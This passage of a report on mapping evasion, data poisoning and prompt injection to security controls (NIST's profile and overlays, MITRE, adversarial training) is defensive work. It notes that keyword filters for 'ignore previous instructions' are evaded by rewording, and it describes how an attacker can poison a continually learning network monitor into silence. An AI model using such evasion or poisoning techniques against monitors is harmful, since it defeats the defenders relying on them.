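The Center for Threat-Informed Defense appears not to have extended either kind of mapping to ATLAS. Its *Mappings Explorer* lists nine sets of mappings, all to ATT&CK. *Cloud Security Built with ATT&CK* (Bergeron, 2026) presents a newer set, for the Cloud Security Alliance's Cloud Controls Matrix, and invites suggestions for which platforms to map next. A firm can still use the existing mappings for the conventional parts of an attack on AI, such as the theft of a password to a training server, but it has to map prompt injection and evasion to controls itself.

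### Coverage in an invented firm

Coverage is the share of listed attacks, or of attack-and-function pairs, that have at least one control. In the following invented example, a firm lists the four attacks against five of the CSF's functions. It leaves out Govern because policies and responsibilities tend to apply to every attack. "Full" means the firm judges the control adequate, and "half" means the control helps but leaves a known gap.

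| Attack | Identify | Protect | Detect | Respond | Recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Half | Half | Half | Half | None |
| Data poisoning | Full | Half | None | Half | Half |
| Direct prompt injection | Half | Half | Half | None | None |
| Indirect prompt injection | Half | Half | None | Half | None |

The table has 20 cells and 14 of them hold a control, so coverage is 70%. One of these is a full control and the other 13 are half controls. If each full control counts as 1 and each half control counts as 0.5, the total is 1 + (13 × 0.5) = 7.5, and weighted coverage is 7.5 ÷ 20, or 37.5%.

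The firm could truthfully report other figures. Every attack has at least one control, so coverage by attack is 100%. Only one cell is full, so a strict auditor could put coverage at 5%. The weighted figure also depends on an arbitrary choice, since a half control need not count for exactly half. At a weight of 0.25 the figure falls to about 21%, and at 0.75 it rises to about 54%. A coverage figure therefore needs its weights and total beside it, and a comparison between two firms that chose their weights separately is probably worthless.

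Both calculations treat the cells as equally important and independent. If the firm's main worry is the email assistant, the two blanks in the last row matter more than anything in the first. The cells are also not independent when one control fills several of them. If the same filter accounts for Protect in both prompt-injection rows, an attacker who gets past it defeats the protection in both.

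### When two analysts disagree

Each cell depends on someone's judgment about whether a control is relevant to an attack, so it's worth checking whether a second person would agree. In another invented example, two analysts separately answer yes or no for each of 40 attack-control pairs.

| | Second analyst: yes | Second analyst: no |
|---|---|---|
| First analyst: yes | 12 | 5 |
| First analyst: no | 5 | 18 |

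They agree on 12 + 18 = 30 of the 40 pairs, or 75%. This flatters them, because two people answering at random would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for that:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Each analyst said yes to 17 pairs, or 42.5%, and no to the other 57.5%. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes 0.425 × 0.425 = 18.1% of the time and both would say no 0.575 × 0.575 = 33.1% of the time, so chance agreement is about 51.1%. The analysts' agreement beyond chance was 0.75 − 0.511 = 0.239, out of a possible 1 − 0.511 = 0.489. Kappa is 0.239 ÷ 0.489, or about 0.49, which means they achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

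The correction matters more when most pairs are unrelated, as they will be if a team checks four attacks against a large catalogue. Suppose both analysts had said no to 30 pairs, never both said yes, and disagreed on the other ten in the same way as before. Agreement would still be 75%, all of it on pairs that nobody would expect to match, but kappa would be about −0.14, slightly worse than chance.

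In the original example, the two analysts approve 17 pairs each, so the totals don't show that they disagree. But if the firm keeps only the pairs that both approved, its mapping has 12 pairs, and if it keeps any pair that either approved, it has 22, almost twice as many.

Scarfone and colleagues suggest having other experts review a sample before the mapping continues, partly to reduce individual bias. They also want the mapper to write down a reason for each relationship. The two analysts could then compare reasons to see whether they disagree about the attack, the control, or only how strong a link must be to count. A high kappa wouldn't prove the analysts right, because both could have learned the same mistake.

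### Mapping by language model

Matching thousands of attack descriptions to thousands of control descriptions seems suited to a language model. *SMSI* (2026) tests this by asking models to retrieve SP 800-53 controls for 94 ATT&CK techniques, with the Center's mapping as the answer key. SecureBERT, a model pretrained on security text, performed best. It scored 0.798 for hits in the top ten, meaning that a correct control appeared among its first ten suggestions for about 75 of the 94 techniques. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.582. This measure is 1 divided by the position of the first correct answer, averaged over all the techniques, so a correct answer in first place counts as 1 and one in second place as 0.5.

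When the researchers trained SecureBERT further on example mappings, its mean reciprocal rank fell to 0.239. They attribute the drop to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of a small set of examples and does worse on new ones. A firm with a few hundred mappings of its own should probably hesitate before training a model on them.

The top-ten measure is also easy to satisfy. The Center lists six controls for credential dumping, but a model that proposed one of them and nine irrelevant ones would score a hit. Because humans made the mapping used as the answer key, the test measures how closely a model matches the Center's analysts, and a model that avoided one of their mistakes would lose marks.

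*A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) covers a related task, in which models match low-level records of a computer's activity to attack techniques. With a basic prompt, a security-specialised model of 8 billion parameters included the right technique among its first five answers 49.2% of the time, well ahead of a general model almost nine times its size. Every model did better when the prompt listed ATT&CK's technique names, and the best was then gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. More capable models might improve on these results, but part of the difficulty is that many techniques are ambiguous without context, because the same action can be routine administration or part of an intrusion.

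Neither study covers attacks on AI systems. The results so far support using a model to draft a shortlist, with a person deciding on each pair. At the accuracy in *SMSI*, that person also has to look beyond the shortlist, because all ten suggestions were wrong for about one technique in five.

### Audits of AI frameworks

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure how much published frameworks leave out. Five researchers audited three documents line by line: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the UK data protection regulator's AI risk toolkit, and ALTAI, a European Commission checklist for trustworthy AI. They looked for security concerns, meaning any recommendation that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written, and scored each one for probability, from 1 to 5, and severity, from 1 to 4. Four industry experts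 then reviewed some of the findings, and a finding was kept if at least three experts accepted it.

The researchers found 136 concerns, 78 of them in the NIST framework, 30 in the UK toolkit and 28 in ALTAI. They measured their consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but can handle more than two people. Alpha was between 0.84 and 0.90, above the usual threshold of 0.8 for high reliability. The two analysts in the invented example would have scored well below that threshold.

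The best-known figure from this audit is that NIST leaves 69.23% of risks unaddressed, compared with 75% for ALTAI and 80% for the UK toolkit. Madhavan and colleagues count a concern as unaddressed if they rated it high or extremely high, so the figure is the share of the flaws they found that they considered serious, not the share of attacks for which the framework has no control. A document whose only flaw was serious would score 100%.

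The percentages also don't match the counts in the same paper. It reports 49 serious concerns out of 78 for NIST (63%), 19 out of 30 for the UK toolkit (63%), and 17 out of 28 for ALTAI (61%). On these counts the three documents are nearly equal, and the 11-point gap between NIST and the UK toolkit disappears. One table also swaps the counts for NIST and ALTAI. When Madhavan and colleagues revised the paper in July 2025, they kept the original percentages in the abstract.

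The audit has other limits, most of which it acknowledges. It ended in May 2024, had no way to estimate how many concerns it missed, and considered each document alone, although a real organisation would combine that document with ordinary security controls. It also notes that the UK toolkit and ALTAI were never meant to be security standards. Its account of why the guidance is hard to use is more convincing. In the NIST framework, 32 of the 78 concerns involve processes that NIST doesn't define fully, and another 20 involve ambiguous terms such as "acceptable limits". An organisation can easily map an attack to guidance this vague, but an assessor will then struggle to check whether anyone has followed it.

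Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* takes the opposite approach and measures what SP 800-53 already covers. It uses expert judgment to score, as a percentage, how well SP 800-53 addresses each of 243 requirements in the Cloud Security Alliance's catalogue of AI controls. The average score is 74.4%. All 243 requirements score above zero, so counting those with any coverage would give 100%, but only 37 (about 15%) reach the top band of 85% or more. The average is also a poor measure of how well SP 800-53 covers AI attacks in particular, because the catalogue includes requirements, such as an audit policy, that any general security standard would cover.

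### What a filled cell is worth

A filled cell means someone judged a control relevant to an attack. The cell would be filled even if the control were switched off, badly configured or easy to evade. For instance, the error-rate alert would fill the Detect cell even though it can miss targeted poisoning.

In its own mapping of resilience controls to ATT&CK, MITRE (2022) describes the effects that controls could have if an organisation tailors, implements and uses them properly, and calls those effects "testable hypotheses" for penetration testers to try out. This caution tends to get lost when other people reuse a mapping. *An investigation of security controls and MITRE ATT&CK techniques* (2022) takes the Center's SP 800-53 pairs, treats each one as a control that mitigates a technique, and calculates coverage metrics from a dataset of 298 controls and 188 techniques. The metrics may be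 useful for ranking controls to consider, but calculating them does not test whether a control mitigates the technique it is paired with.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid 2026* (2026) scores detection rules for precision and for robustness, roughly how hard they are to evade, and identifies which ways of carrying out a technique each rule would catch. The scoring applies to ATT&CK, but the same approach would be valuable for prompt injection. A rule that searches incoming text for "ignore previous instructions" detects only one way of writing an injection, so an attacker can evade it by using different wording.

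People who defend mapping mostly claim that it saves work and helps staff communicate, not that it proves a system is secure. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense says its mappings spare each organisation the baseline work, so staff can spend their time on how controls and threats relate in their own environment. The Center's *Mappings Use Cases* adds that mappings let engineers and security officers see which techniques their controls address, and give them a wider shared vocabulary. This vocabulary is useful for AI systems because a data scientist who talks about robustness and an auditor who asks about SI-10 may be discussing the same filter. Once a firm has listed a control against data poisoning, it can also record who runs that control, and it sometimes finds that nobody does.

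The strongest argument for mapping is that it shows gaps. An empty cell is better evidence than a filled one, provided the mapper looked properly and the scope didn't exclude the relevant controls. In the invented firm, the blank under Detect for indirect prompt injection means an attacker could be directing the email assistant without anyone in the SOC receiving an alert. The firm can act on that gap before deciding how much its half controls are worth.

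Keeping the mapping accurate takes continuing work. Jon Baker, the Center's research director, calls such mappings "often error prone and difficult to maintain", according to Infosec Institute's *How to map MITRE ATT&CK against security controls*. He was speaking of ATT&CK, and a mapping to an AI catalogue with monthly releases is probably harder to maintain. To keep its table useful, a firm should record the date and result of the last test for every cell. Many of these entries will be blank at first, and the blanks show what to test next.

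## How do NIST's profile and overlays place attacks on AI?

Many firms map attacks to controls on their own, duplicating each other's work. NIST is doing some of this mapping centrally through a profile and a set of overlays. The profile adds notes and priorities for AI to the 106 outcomes of the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF). The overlays adapt individual SP 800-53 controls to particular kinds of AI system.

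Least privilege, the rule that nobody gets more access than their job requires, shows how the layers connect. In the profile, Megas and colleagues discuss it under outcome PR.AA-05, on access permissions, and recommend giving AI agents only the permissions their role needs. They rate the outcome a high priority for securing AI and list AC-06, the SP 800-53 control for least privilege, among the references. The planned overlay describes the accounts AC-06 should cover in an AI system, such as those that run training, so a security team can trace the goal to accounts it can inspect.

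### Three focus areas

NIST published a concept paper for the profile in February 2025 and held a public workshop that April. People from the AI and security communities strongly suggested building on the CSF, according to Megas and colleagues. Three working sessions followed in August and September, one for each of the profile's focus areas.

Secure covers protecting AI systems, including their data and supply chains. Defend covers using AI in an organisation's own security work, such as sorting alerts. Thwart covers resisting attackers who use AI, for example to write convincing phishing emails. Attacks on AI belong mainly under Secure, but the areas overlap. A model that sorts alerts falls under Defend, but it also falls under Secure because attackers can poison or evade it.

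Megas and colleagues deliberately leave "AI" undefined. Their examples include chatbots, agents, search engines, expert systems and software that balances the load on a power grid. This breadth probably explains some of the vagueness in the tables, since a note that has to apply to both a chatbot and a load balancer can't include much about prompt injection.

### How to read a row

The profile has one table for each CSF function and one row for each outcome. The row for ID.AM-07, an outcome under Identify, is a good example because it mentions poisoning:

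| Part of the row | Content, in brief |
|---|---|
| CSF outcome | The organisation maintains inventories of data and metadata |
| General considerations | None, but three SP 800-53 controls as references: CM-12, CM-13 and SI-12 |
| Secure | Priority 1. Track where datasets came from and how training software transforms them. Modified data could indicate poisoning |
| Defend | Priority 1. AI can help find, label and classify the organisation's data |
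| Thwart | Priority 3. Standard cybersecurity practices apply |

Priority 1 is high, 2 is moderate and 3 is "foundational", which Megas and colleagues say does not mean low. They describe the ratings as subjective and expect organisations to adjust them. For example, a firm that trains a fraud model on purchased data has good reason to keep ID.AM-07 at 1, while one that only rents a chatbot might lower its priority because it has no training data of its own to list.

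The profile uses "Standard cybersecurity practices apply" where it identifies nothing specific to AI about an outcome in that focus area. The outcome can still be important. For example, the profile gives GV.SC-07, on risks from suppliers, a priority of 1 under Secure while saying that the method of handling those risks stays largely the same.

Each row also lists references to other catalogues. Across Govern, Identify, Protect and Detect, Megas and colleagues repeatedly cite OWASP's LLM03, Supply Chain, even for an outcome about having enough computing capacity. They never cite LLM01, Prompt Injection, by number. Since OWASP renumbered its list in August 2026, LLM03 has meant Excessive Agency, so a reader who looks up the reference in the current edition will find the wrong risk.

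### Where the attacks appear

For each attack, the table below counts how many outcomes in these four functions have rows that name it. It combines direct and indirect prompt injection because Megas and colleagues don't separate them. The last column counts "adversarial input", a broader term for input crafted to make a model misbehave. The term includes evasion and could include prompt injection.

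| Function | Outcomes | Only standard practices under Secure | Data poisoning | Prompt injection | Evasion | Adversarial input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 31 | 18 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Identify | 21 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Protect | 22 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Detect | 11 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Three attacks and four functions make 12 pairs. Seven of these have at least one mention by name (58%), or nine (75%) if adversarial input counts as evasion. But a team that wants to protect its AI systems will naturally read the general notes and the Secure column, where only three of the 12 pairs are mentioned by name (25%). The other four pairs mentioned by name appear only under Defend.

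#### Data poisoning

The split between columns matters most in Govern, where all four mentions of poisoning are under Defend. Under GV.RM-04, for example, an organisation sets out its options for responding to risk. Megas and colleagues write only that standard practices apply in the Secure column, but in the Defend column they advise preparing specific responses to prompt injection, data poisoning and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model. A firm that screens job applicants with AI needs that advice as much as one that uses AI to sort alerts, but it would find the advice only in the column about cyber defence.

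The most concrete example of poisoning is also in the Defend column, under GV.SC-01 on supply-chain risk, and involves a model that monitors a network and keeps learning from daily activity. An attacker works out what triggers the model's alarm, then triggers it repeatedly while the network keeps working normally. The model may learn that this behaviour produces false alarms and stop alerting anyone, so the attacker can then use the same behaviour in a real attack. Megas and colleagues suggest validating the training data or not letting the model learn while in use. Restricting access to stored datasets wouldn't prevent this attack, because the attacker never needs to open a training file.

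Protect has more mentions, with four, but three of them are the same sentence, which lists kinds of poisoning as examples of threats to data. It appears under PR.DS-01, PR.DS-02 and PR.DS-10, which cover stored data, data in transit and data in use. Under PR.DS-01, Megas and colleagues add that a model won't train well on tampered data, and that the usual remedies apply, such as encryption and backups. This fits crude poisoning, but a model with a backdoor can still train well. Encryption also doesn't help if the data was already bad when the firm collected it.

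The fourth entry, PR.DS-11, is more useful. It recommends protected and tested backups that include "validated model versions" and "clean training datasets". This goes beyond the ordinary integrity check, which a poisoned model could pass, but the firm must still work out how to establish that a dataset is clean.

#### Prompt injection

Megas and colleagues mention prompt injection under three outcomes in these functions: risk responses in GV.RM-04, sources of threat intelligence in ID.RA-02, and staff training in PR.AT-02. They mention it under Secure only for ID.RA-02, where they point out that new injection techniques are more likely to appear in AI journals than in the usual security sources. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't describe anything that the operator of an email assistant could build.

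Other rows contain more practical advice without naming the attack. Besides least privilege in PR.AA-05, Megas and colleagues recommend under PR.PS-05 that organisations sandbox, supervise or forbid code execution by agents. A sandbox is an isolated environment where code can do limited harm. Under DE.CM-01, they recommend monitoring traffic from AI systems separately, so that analysts can tell whether a person or an AI system started an event. If an injected instruction made an assistant contact an unfamiliar server, the SOC could then begin its investigation with the AI traffic.

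Under PR.DS-10, Megas and colleagues explain why data leaks are hard to prevent. Developers can control precisely which records an ordinary database query returns, but they have less control over what a system that searches by meaning retrieves and passes to the user. An injected request for private messages would exploit this weaker control, although Megas and colleagues make the point about data leaks in general.

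A search of the profile for "prompt injection" would therefore miss most of the relevant advice. A firm could solve this by adding its own attack labels to the rows. It should label direct and indirect injection separately, because training users not to probe the chatbot might deter a few direct injections by staff but does nothing about an indirect injection sent by email.

#### Evasion

Megas and colleagues name evasion only once, under ID.RA-01, where they advise including it in vulnerability management. That mention is also in the Defend column. "Adversarial input" appears in six rows, two of them in Detect, so Detect isn't quite as empty as it looks from counting attack names alone.

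The entries for DE.CM-09 and DE.AE-02 give little detail. Under DE.CM-09, Megas and colleagues write that organisations "may" monitor a model's inputs and outputs for signs of attack. Under DE.AE-02, they call for analysis of any adversarial input found. Under Secure, they write that standard practices apply to each of the other five outcomes on analysing events. A SOC analyst who suspects that someone has altered a file to get past the malware model learns that the event deserves analysis, but not which records to compare or what would confirm the suspicion.

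#### After an attack

Under Respond, Megas and colleagues give a priority of 1 to RS.AN-03, on finding the cause of an incident, and warn that attacks such as adversarial input may call for new expertise and tools. For RS.AN-07, they ask responders to preserve the version of the dataset, the time of training and the model's hyperparameters, which are settings chosen for the training process. Without these records, an investigator might know that a model misbehaves but be unable to find out which data caused it.

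Some of the advice on recovery is under other functions. ID.IM-04, the outcome on incident plans, covers reducing the model's access to data and tools, examining logs, and restoring an earlier model and possibly an earlier dataset. This is among the most practical entries for poisoning, yet its priority under Secure is only 3. According to PR.IR-03, restoring an older model won't help if it has the same weakness, and building a resistant one may be difficult. Restoring an older model is therefore more promising after poisoning than after evasion. It may predate the poisoned data, but it will often misjudge the same altered file that evaded the newer model.

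### From outcomes to controls

NIST proposed the overlays in an August 2025 concept paper, under the name Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). According to the project's web page, they cover whole systems as well as particular components, such as training data, configuration settings and model weights (the numerical parameters learned in training). The page lists five use cases, and in January 2026 NIST circulated an outline that arranged them in four volumes, with a separate overview (NIST, 2026).

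| Volume | Use cases | Which of the four attacks it would naturally cover |
|---|---|---|
| 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | Evasion, data poisoning |
| 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI | Direct and indirect prompt injection, data poisoning |
| 8605C | Controls for AI developers | Mainly data poisoning |
| 8605D | Agentic AI, with one agent or several | Mainly indirect prompt injection |

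The last column is inferred from the titles, because only the predictive volume has an outline so far. None of the controls worked out in that outline mentions prompt injection, so the attack OWASP's voters rank first has no overlay yet. The volume on agents, where an injected instruction can do the most damage, is last in the planned order.

NIST describes three steps for building an overlay. The drafters first map the attacks and mitigations in NIST's taxonomy to SP 800-53 controls, then identify the controls an organisation should already have. Finally, they tailor the selected controls to the use case, which can mean changing a requirement, filling in a value that SP 800-53 leaves open, or adding to the explanatory discussion.

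The second step assumes that the organisation has already implemented NIST's "moderate" baseline, a standard selection of controls for systems whose compromise would do serious but not catastrophic harm. This keeps the overlay short, because it doesn't have to repeat the rules on passwords and locked server rooms. But a small company without that baseline could implement every control in the overlay and still lack many ordinary safeguards. NIST says it will revisit the assumption and has invited alternatives.

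#### Two predictive systems

The August concept paper had four use cases for predictive AI, and the January outline has two. In the first, a firm uses sensor readings to predict when machinery will fail and to issue work orders automatically. In the second, it uses a model to screen job applicants and predict who will succeed. The first model then learns from the maintenance that the machines turned out to need, and the second from the interviews and hiring decisions that follow.

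NIST distinguishes the two by their data. The factory data is proprietary, while the recruitment system takes input from the public. An attacker who wants to tamper with the sensor readings therefore probably has to get into the factory's systems first, whereas an applicant can try to evade the screening model just by rewriting a CV. If many fake applications reach the training data, they could also influence the next version of the model.

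#### What the overlay adds to AC-06

AC-06 in SP 800-53 requires an organisation to give users, and software acting for them, only the access they need. NIST leaves this requirement unchanged and adds a discussion of how it applies to predictive AI. NIST recommends separate identities for the software that trains the model, the service that runs it and the agents that monitor it. Each service account should have access only to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. The access these accounts need will change over the system's life, so the organisation will have to keep reviewing it.

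In the recruitment system, the account that runs the model might be able to read new CVs but not change the stored ones. Only the training account could read the hiring results and save a new model. Someone who stole the first account's credentials could see applicants' data but couldn't corrupt the training set. An assessor could check this by comparing each account with its list of permissions.

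NIST links AC-06 to two attacks in its taxonomy, data poisoning (NISTAML.013) and model poisoning (NISTAML.011), in which the attacker changes the model itself. The link is reasonable when the attacker is an intruder or a dishonest employee, but weaker when the attacker is an applicant who submits misleading CVs, because the public is supposed to be able to submit CVs. A mapping table that records only "AC-06, data poisoning" would not show this difference.

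#### Eleven worked examples

The outline details 11 controls and control enhancements, which are optional additions to a base control. Five of them are already in the moderate baseline. The outline adds discussion to all 11 but changes no requirements. Only RA-05, on vulnerability scanning, has a new value, which is for how often to scan. SP 800-53 leaves this to each organisation, and NIST suggests scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals that depend on risk.

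This matters to an assessor because the discussion in SP 800-53 explains a control without adding requirements. Suppose a firm applies least privilege to its staff but runs training, monitoring and the live model from one shared account. The new discussion recommends against this. The assessor could argue that it already breaches AC-06, but would have to rely on the control's general wording.

The attack identifiers allow a more precise count than the profile does. Four of the 11 controls list evasion (NISTAML.022): CM-04 on analysing the impact of changes, SA-11(02) on threat modelling, SA-15(01) on quality metrics and SA-15(08) on reusing threat information. All four help people assess or develop the system, but none detects or blocks an evasive input when it arrives. Four controls list data poisoning in its general or targeted form, and none lists backdoor poisoning, which has its own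 identifier.

The mapping also has at least one inconsistency. In the discussion of SI-04(02), on automated monitoring, NIST says that monitoring tools should identify poisoning and evasion. But the only attack identifier it lists for the control is NISTAML.031, model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it. Software that reads only the identifier field would not link SI-04(02) to poisoning or evasion. NIST can easily correct this in the draft, but many users will rely on that field once the overlays are published in machine-readable form.

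NIST lists another 48 controls and enhancements for possible inclusion and says the list is incomplete. Some look important for these attacks, including SI-10 on validating input and SR-04 on provenance. But neither the worked examples nor the further candidates include anything from SP 800-53's incident response and contingency planning families. A firm with the moderate baseline would have general controls from both families, but no guidance on adapting them to a poisoned model. The nearest candidates are SI-07(05), on automated responses to integrity violations, and SI-17, on fail-safe procedures.

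The overlay outline therefore doesn't yet fully support the profile's advice on what to do after an attack. A team could read in the profile that it should preserve the training dataset and restore an older model, but the outline has no incident-response control adapted for this.

### Where both projects stand

Both documents are at an early stage. Megas and colleagues published the profile as an "initial preliminary draft" on 16 December 2025, with comments due by 30 January 2026. NIST held a second workshop on 14 January to discuss the profile and the overlays. In March 2026, the December text was still the only version listed. NIST said in its announcement that comments would shape the "next and final version", but according to the draft, an initial public draft will come first, so it's unclear how many stages remain.

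NIST's questions to reviewers show where it was unsure of the design. Megas and colleagues asked whether readers wanted the three focus areas side by side or separately, whether a spreadsheet would be easier to use than about 70 pages of tables, and which gaps remained between current practice and what AI requires. Separate versions would be shorter, but NIST would first have to copy some advice between them. For example, a Secure edition made from the December text would lose every mention of poisoning in Govern.

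The overlays are behind schedule. NIST planned to publish drafts of the overview and the predictive volume by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June). On 20 October 2026, the January outline was still the latest document listed on the project page. NIST had planned to finish the series in 2027, if resources allowed.

On that date, NIST also announced a new name for the project, Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). NIST attributes the change to an executive order of 29 September 2026, which requires federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The project still covers the same five use cases, so the new name doesn't narrow it to systems more capable than people. NIST has not altered documents it had already issued, so anyone searching for this material will need both names.

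The new abbreviation is also ambiguous, because SP 800-53 already uses "SI" for System and Information Integrity, the family that contains SI-04 and SI-10. "SI controls" could now mean controls for AI systems or controls from that family, including in an overlay that uses both.

### Extend the old frameworks or build new ones?

NIST's approach is for organisations to protect AI through the frameworks they already use. Megas and colleagues say the profile is not meant to replace existing frameworks, and they expect readers to already have a security programme. Other organisations have set out AI risks and controls in their own documents.

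The best argument for extending existing cybersecurity frameworks to AI is that much of the work is the same. For 43 of the 85 outcomes from Govern to Detect, Megas and colleagues conclude that standard practices are enough to secure an AI system. Most of the tactics in MITRE ATLAS also come from ordinary intrusion. If a firm adopted a separate AI framework, it could end up with two rules, two owners and two audits for the same training server. An attacker with a stolen password to that server could exploit any gap between the two frameworks.

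One argument for a separate framework is that attacks on AI are easy to overlook when the wording is general. Evasion is named only once across four tables of the profile, and a reader who didn't already know about it could easily miss it. Some of the evidence for a separate framework comes from Megas and colleagues themselves, who describe AI vulnerabilities as harder to predict, diagnose and fix than those of other systems, and call for new incident categories, records and expertise. Someone designing a framework around the attacks would start with these differences rather than try to fit the attacks into 106 existing outcomes.

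Reusing an old control can also mean reusing an old assumption. In the overlay outline, NIST applies SI-03(08), on detecting unauthorised commands, by recommending that software check incoming data for system commands much as it looks for SQL injection. That is reasonable for a model that only scores sensor readings. Applying the same advice in the generative volume would repeat the comparison with SQL injection that David C considers dangerous.

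The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a separate catalogue for AI, the AI Controls Matrix, but built it on its existing Cloud Controls Matrix, so it is partly an extension. Open Security Architecture gives SP 800-53 an average score of about 74% for how well it addresses the AI matrix, which offers some support both for extending existing catalogues and for writing separate ones. A firm that has implemented SP 800-53 would already meet some of the AI matrix's requirements, but most of the matrix's controls require something that SP 800-53 doesn't fully provide.

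Google's Secure AI Framework, published in 2023, combines the two approaches. Its first principle is to extend strong security foundations to AI, and another is to bring AI into the organisation's normal detection and response. But the accompanying risk map starts from the attacks, treating data poisoning, prompt injection and model evasion as separate risks. It matches each risk to controls and distinguishes companies that create models from those that use them. A developer worried about prompt injection can look it up directly, which is difficult in NIST's profile.

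For a firm that already uses SP 800-53, extending it seems better than adopting a separate framework, because the attack identifiers in the overlays can provide much of what a separate framework offers. If NIST fills in the identifiers consistently, a team could sort the same controls by attack or by control family. This wouldn't help a start-up with no security programme, which would probably get more from a shorter, AI-specific list.

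NIST has left open whether AI needs new requirements or only new explanations of existing ones. It has invited proposals for controls that SP 800-53 doesn't contain, but its first 11 examples only explain existing controls. A firm could meet the letter of all 11 as they stand without ever testing its model against an altered input.

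## Which controls address evasion and data poisoning?

A firm can use several controls against evasion and data poisoning, including testing a model against altered inputs. The main preventive controls fall under Identify or Protect. Researchers have measured how well some of these work against determined attackers, while the case for others rests mostly on common sense.

### Finding and testing the models worth evading

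Evasion matters most where somebody gains from a wrong verdict, as with a malware scanner, a spam filter or a fraud model. A firm should therefore start with an inventory of the models that make security decisions, including those in products it has bought. Each entry should record who can submit inputs, whether they see a score as well as the verdict, and what happens when the model is wrong. The inventory helps a team decide which other controls are worth having, though it doesn't stop any attack itself.

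In adversarial testing, a team attacks its own model with altered inputs. The testers need an attack budget, which limits how much they may change each input. For images, the budget usually limits the change to each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255. With a budget of 8/255, a value of 100 can move anywhere between 92 and 108, which is hard to see. The test measures the model's robust accuracy, the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly under attack.

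Robust accuracy, meaning a model's accuracy under attack, depends on the attack used to measure it. *MeanSparse* (2024) presents a way to make an already trained model harder to attack, and tests it with an attack designed to get around that method. This attack reduced accuracy more than a standard attack did, but the method still provided a significant benefit. A team that runs only standard attacks will probably overestimate its model's robustness.

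*Auto-ART* (2026), which describes software for automated testing, argues that testing with several kinds of budget exposes failures that a single kind would hide. Real attackers aren't bound by a budget. A test limited to tiny colour changes would have missed the cropped and blurred images in NIST's phishing example.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses these attacks to improve the model. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the goal as a min-max problem:

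min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For a fraud model, x is a payment and y is its correct label, fraudulent or legitimate. θ stands for the model's parameters. δ is a change the thief makes to the payment, and S is the set of allowed changes. L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse, and E is the average over payments drawn from the data.

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the change in S that makes the model most wrong. In the outer minimization, the developer chooses parameters that keep the loss low even after that change. In practice, the developer attacks each batch of training examples, then trains the model on the altered versions with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that raises the loss and moves it back into S whenever it leaves.

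If the loss is small for every change in S, no change in S can fool the model. But the training attack searches for the worst change and could miss it. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search many times without finding much worse changes, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that none exist. The guarantee also doesn't cover changes outside S. For the fraud model, S might include the amount and time of the payment, which the thief controls, but not the age of the customer's account. If thieves can buy old accounts, the developer has defined S too narrowly.

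In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives more recent results from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with the same combination of four attacks. The table shows the most robust model for each dataset, and the last column compares that model's accuracy on unaltered images with that of the best ordinary model.

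| Dataset | Budget per colour value | Accuracy, unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 5.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 21.0 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 12.2 points |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so someone may have done better since. Models have improved since 2017, but on CIFAR-10 the attacks still defeated the best one on about one in five of the images it had classified correctly. The figures also depend heavily on how the attacker's changes are limited. When the limit applies to the total change to an image rather than the change to each value, the best result on CIFAR-10 is 87.28%.

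Some of the gap in the last column comes from comparing models of different designs. When Bunzel compared robust and ordinary models of the same design, the robust ones were on average 4 to 14 points less accurate on unaltered images, depending on the dataset and budget. For a fraud model that classifies 100,000 payments a day, a four-point loss would mean 4,000 more errors a day, most of them probably affecting honest customers. Results on images may not carry over to payments, so a firm has to measure both accuracies on its own data.

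Adversarial training is therefore worth considering for a firm that trains its own model and can describe what an attacker can change. A firm that buys a malware scanner can't retrain it, but can ask the vendor for the scanner's robust accuracy and the attack and budget used to measure it.

### Input checks

Software can reject malformed inputs, such as a payment with a negative amount, before they reach the model, but evasive inputs are usually well formed. Software can also transform every input to disturb an attacker's changes. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) notes that routine preprocessing, particularly image compression, can make adversarial images much less effective.

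Compression takes little computation and is often already in place. But an attacker who queries the whole system sees verdicts on compressed images, and so will tend to keep the changes that survive compression. The equivalent for a malware scanner might be to remove unused data from a program before scoring it. This could defeat an attacker who pads a file, but not one who rearranges the code.

### Query limits and hidden scores

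A black-box attacker, who has no copy of the model, has to learn from its outputs. If the fraud model returns a score, the thief can change one detail of a payment and see the score fall from 0.91 to 0.88. The payment is still blocked, but the thief knows the change helped. If the model returns only "approve" or "block", both versions return "block" and the thief learns much less.

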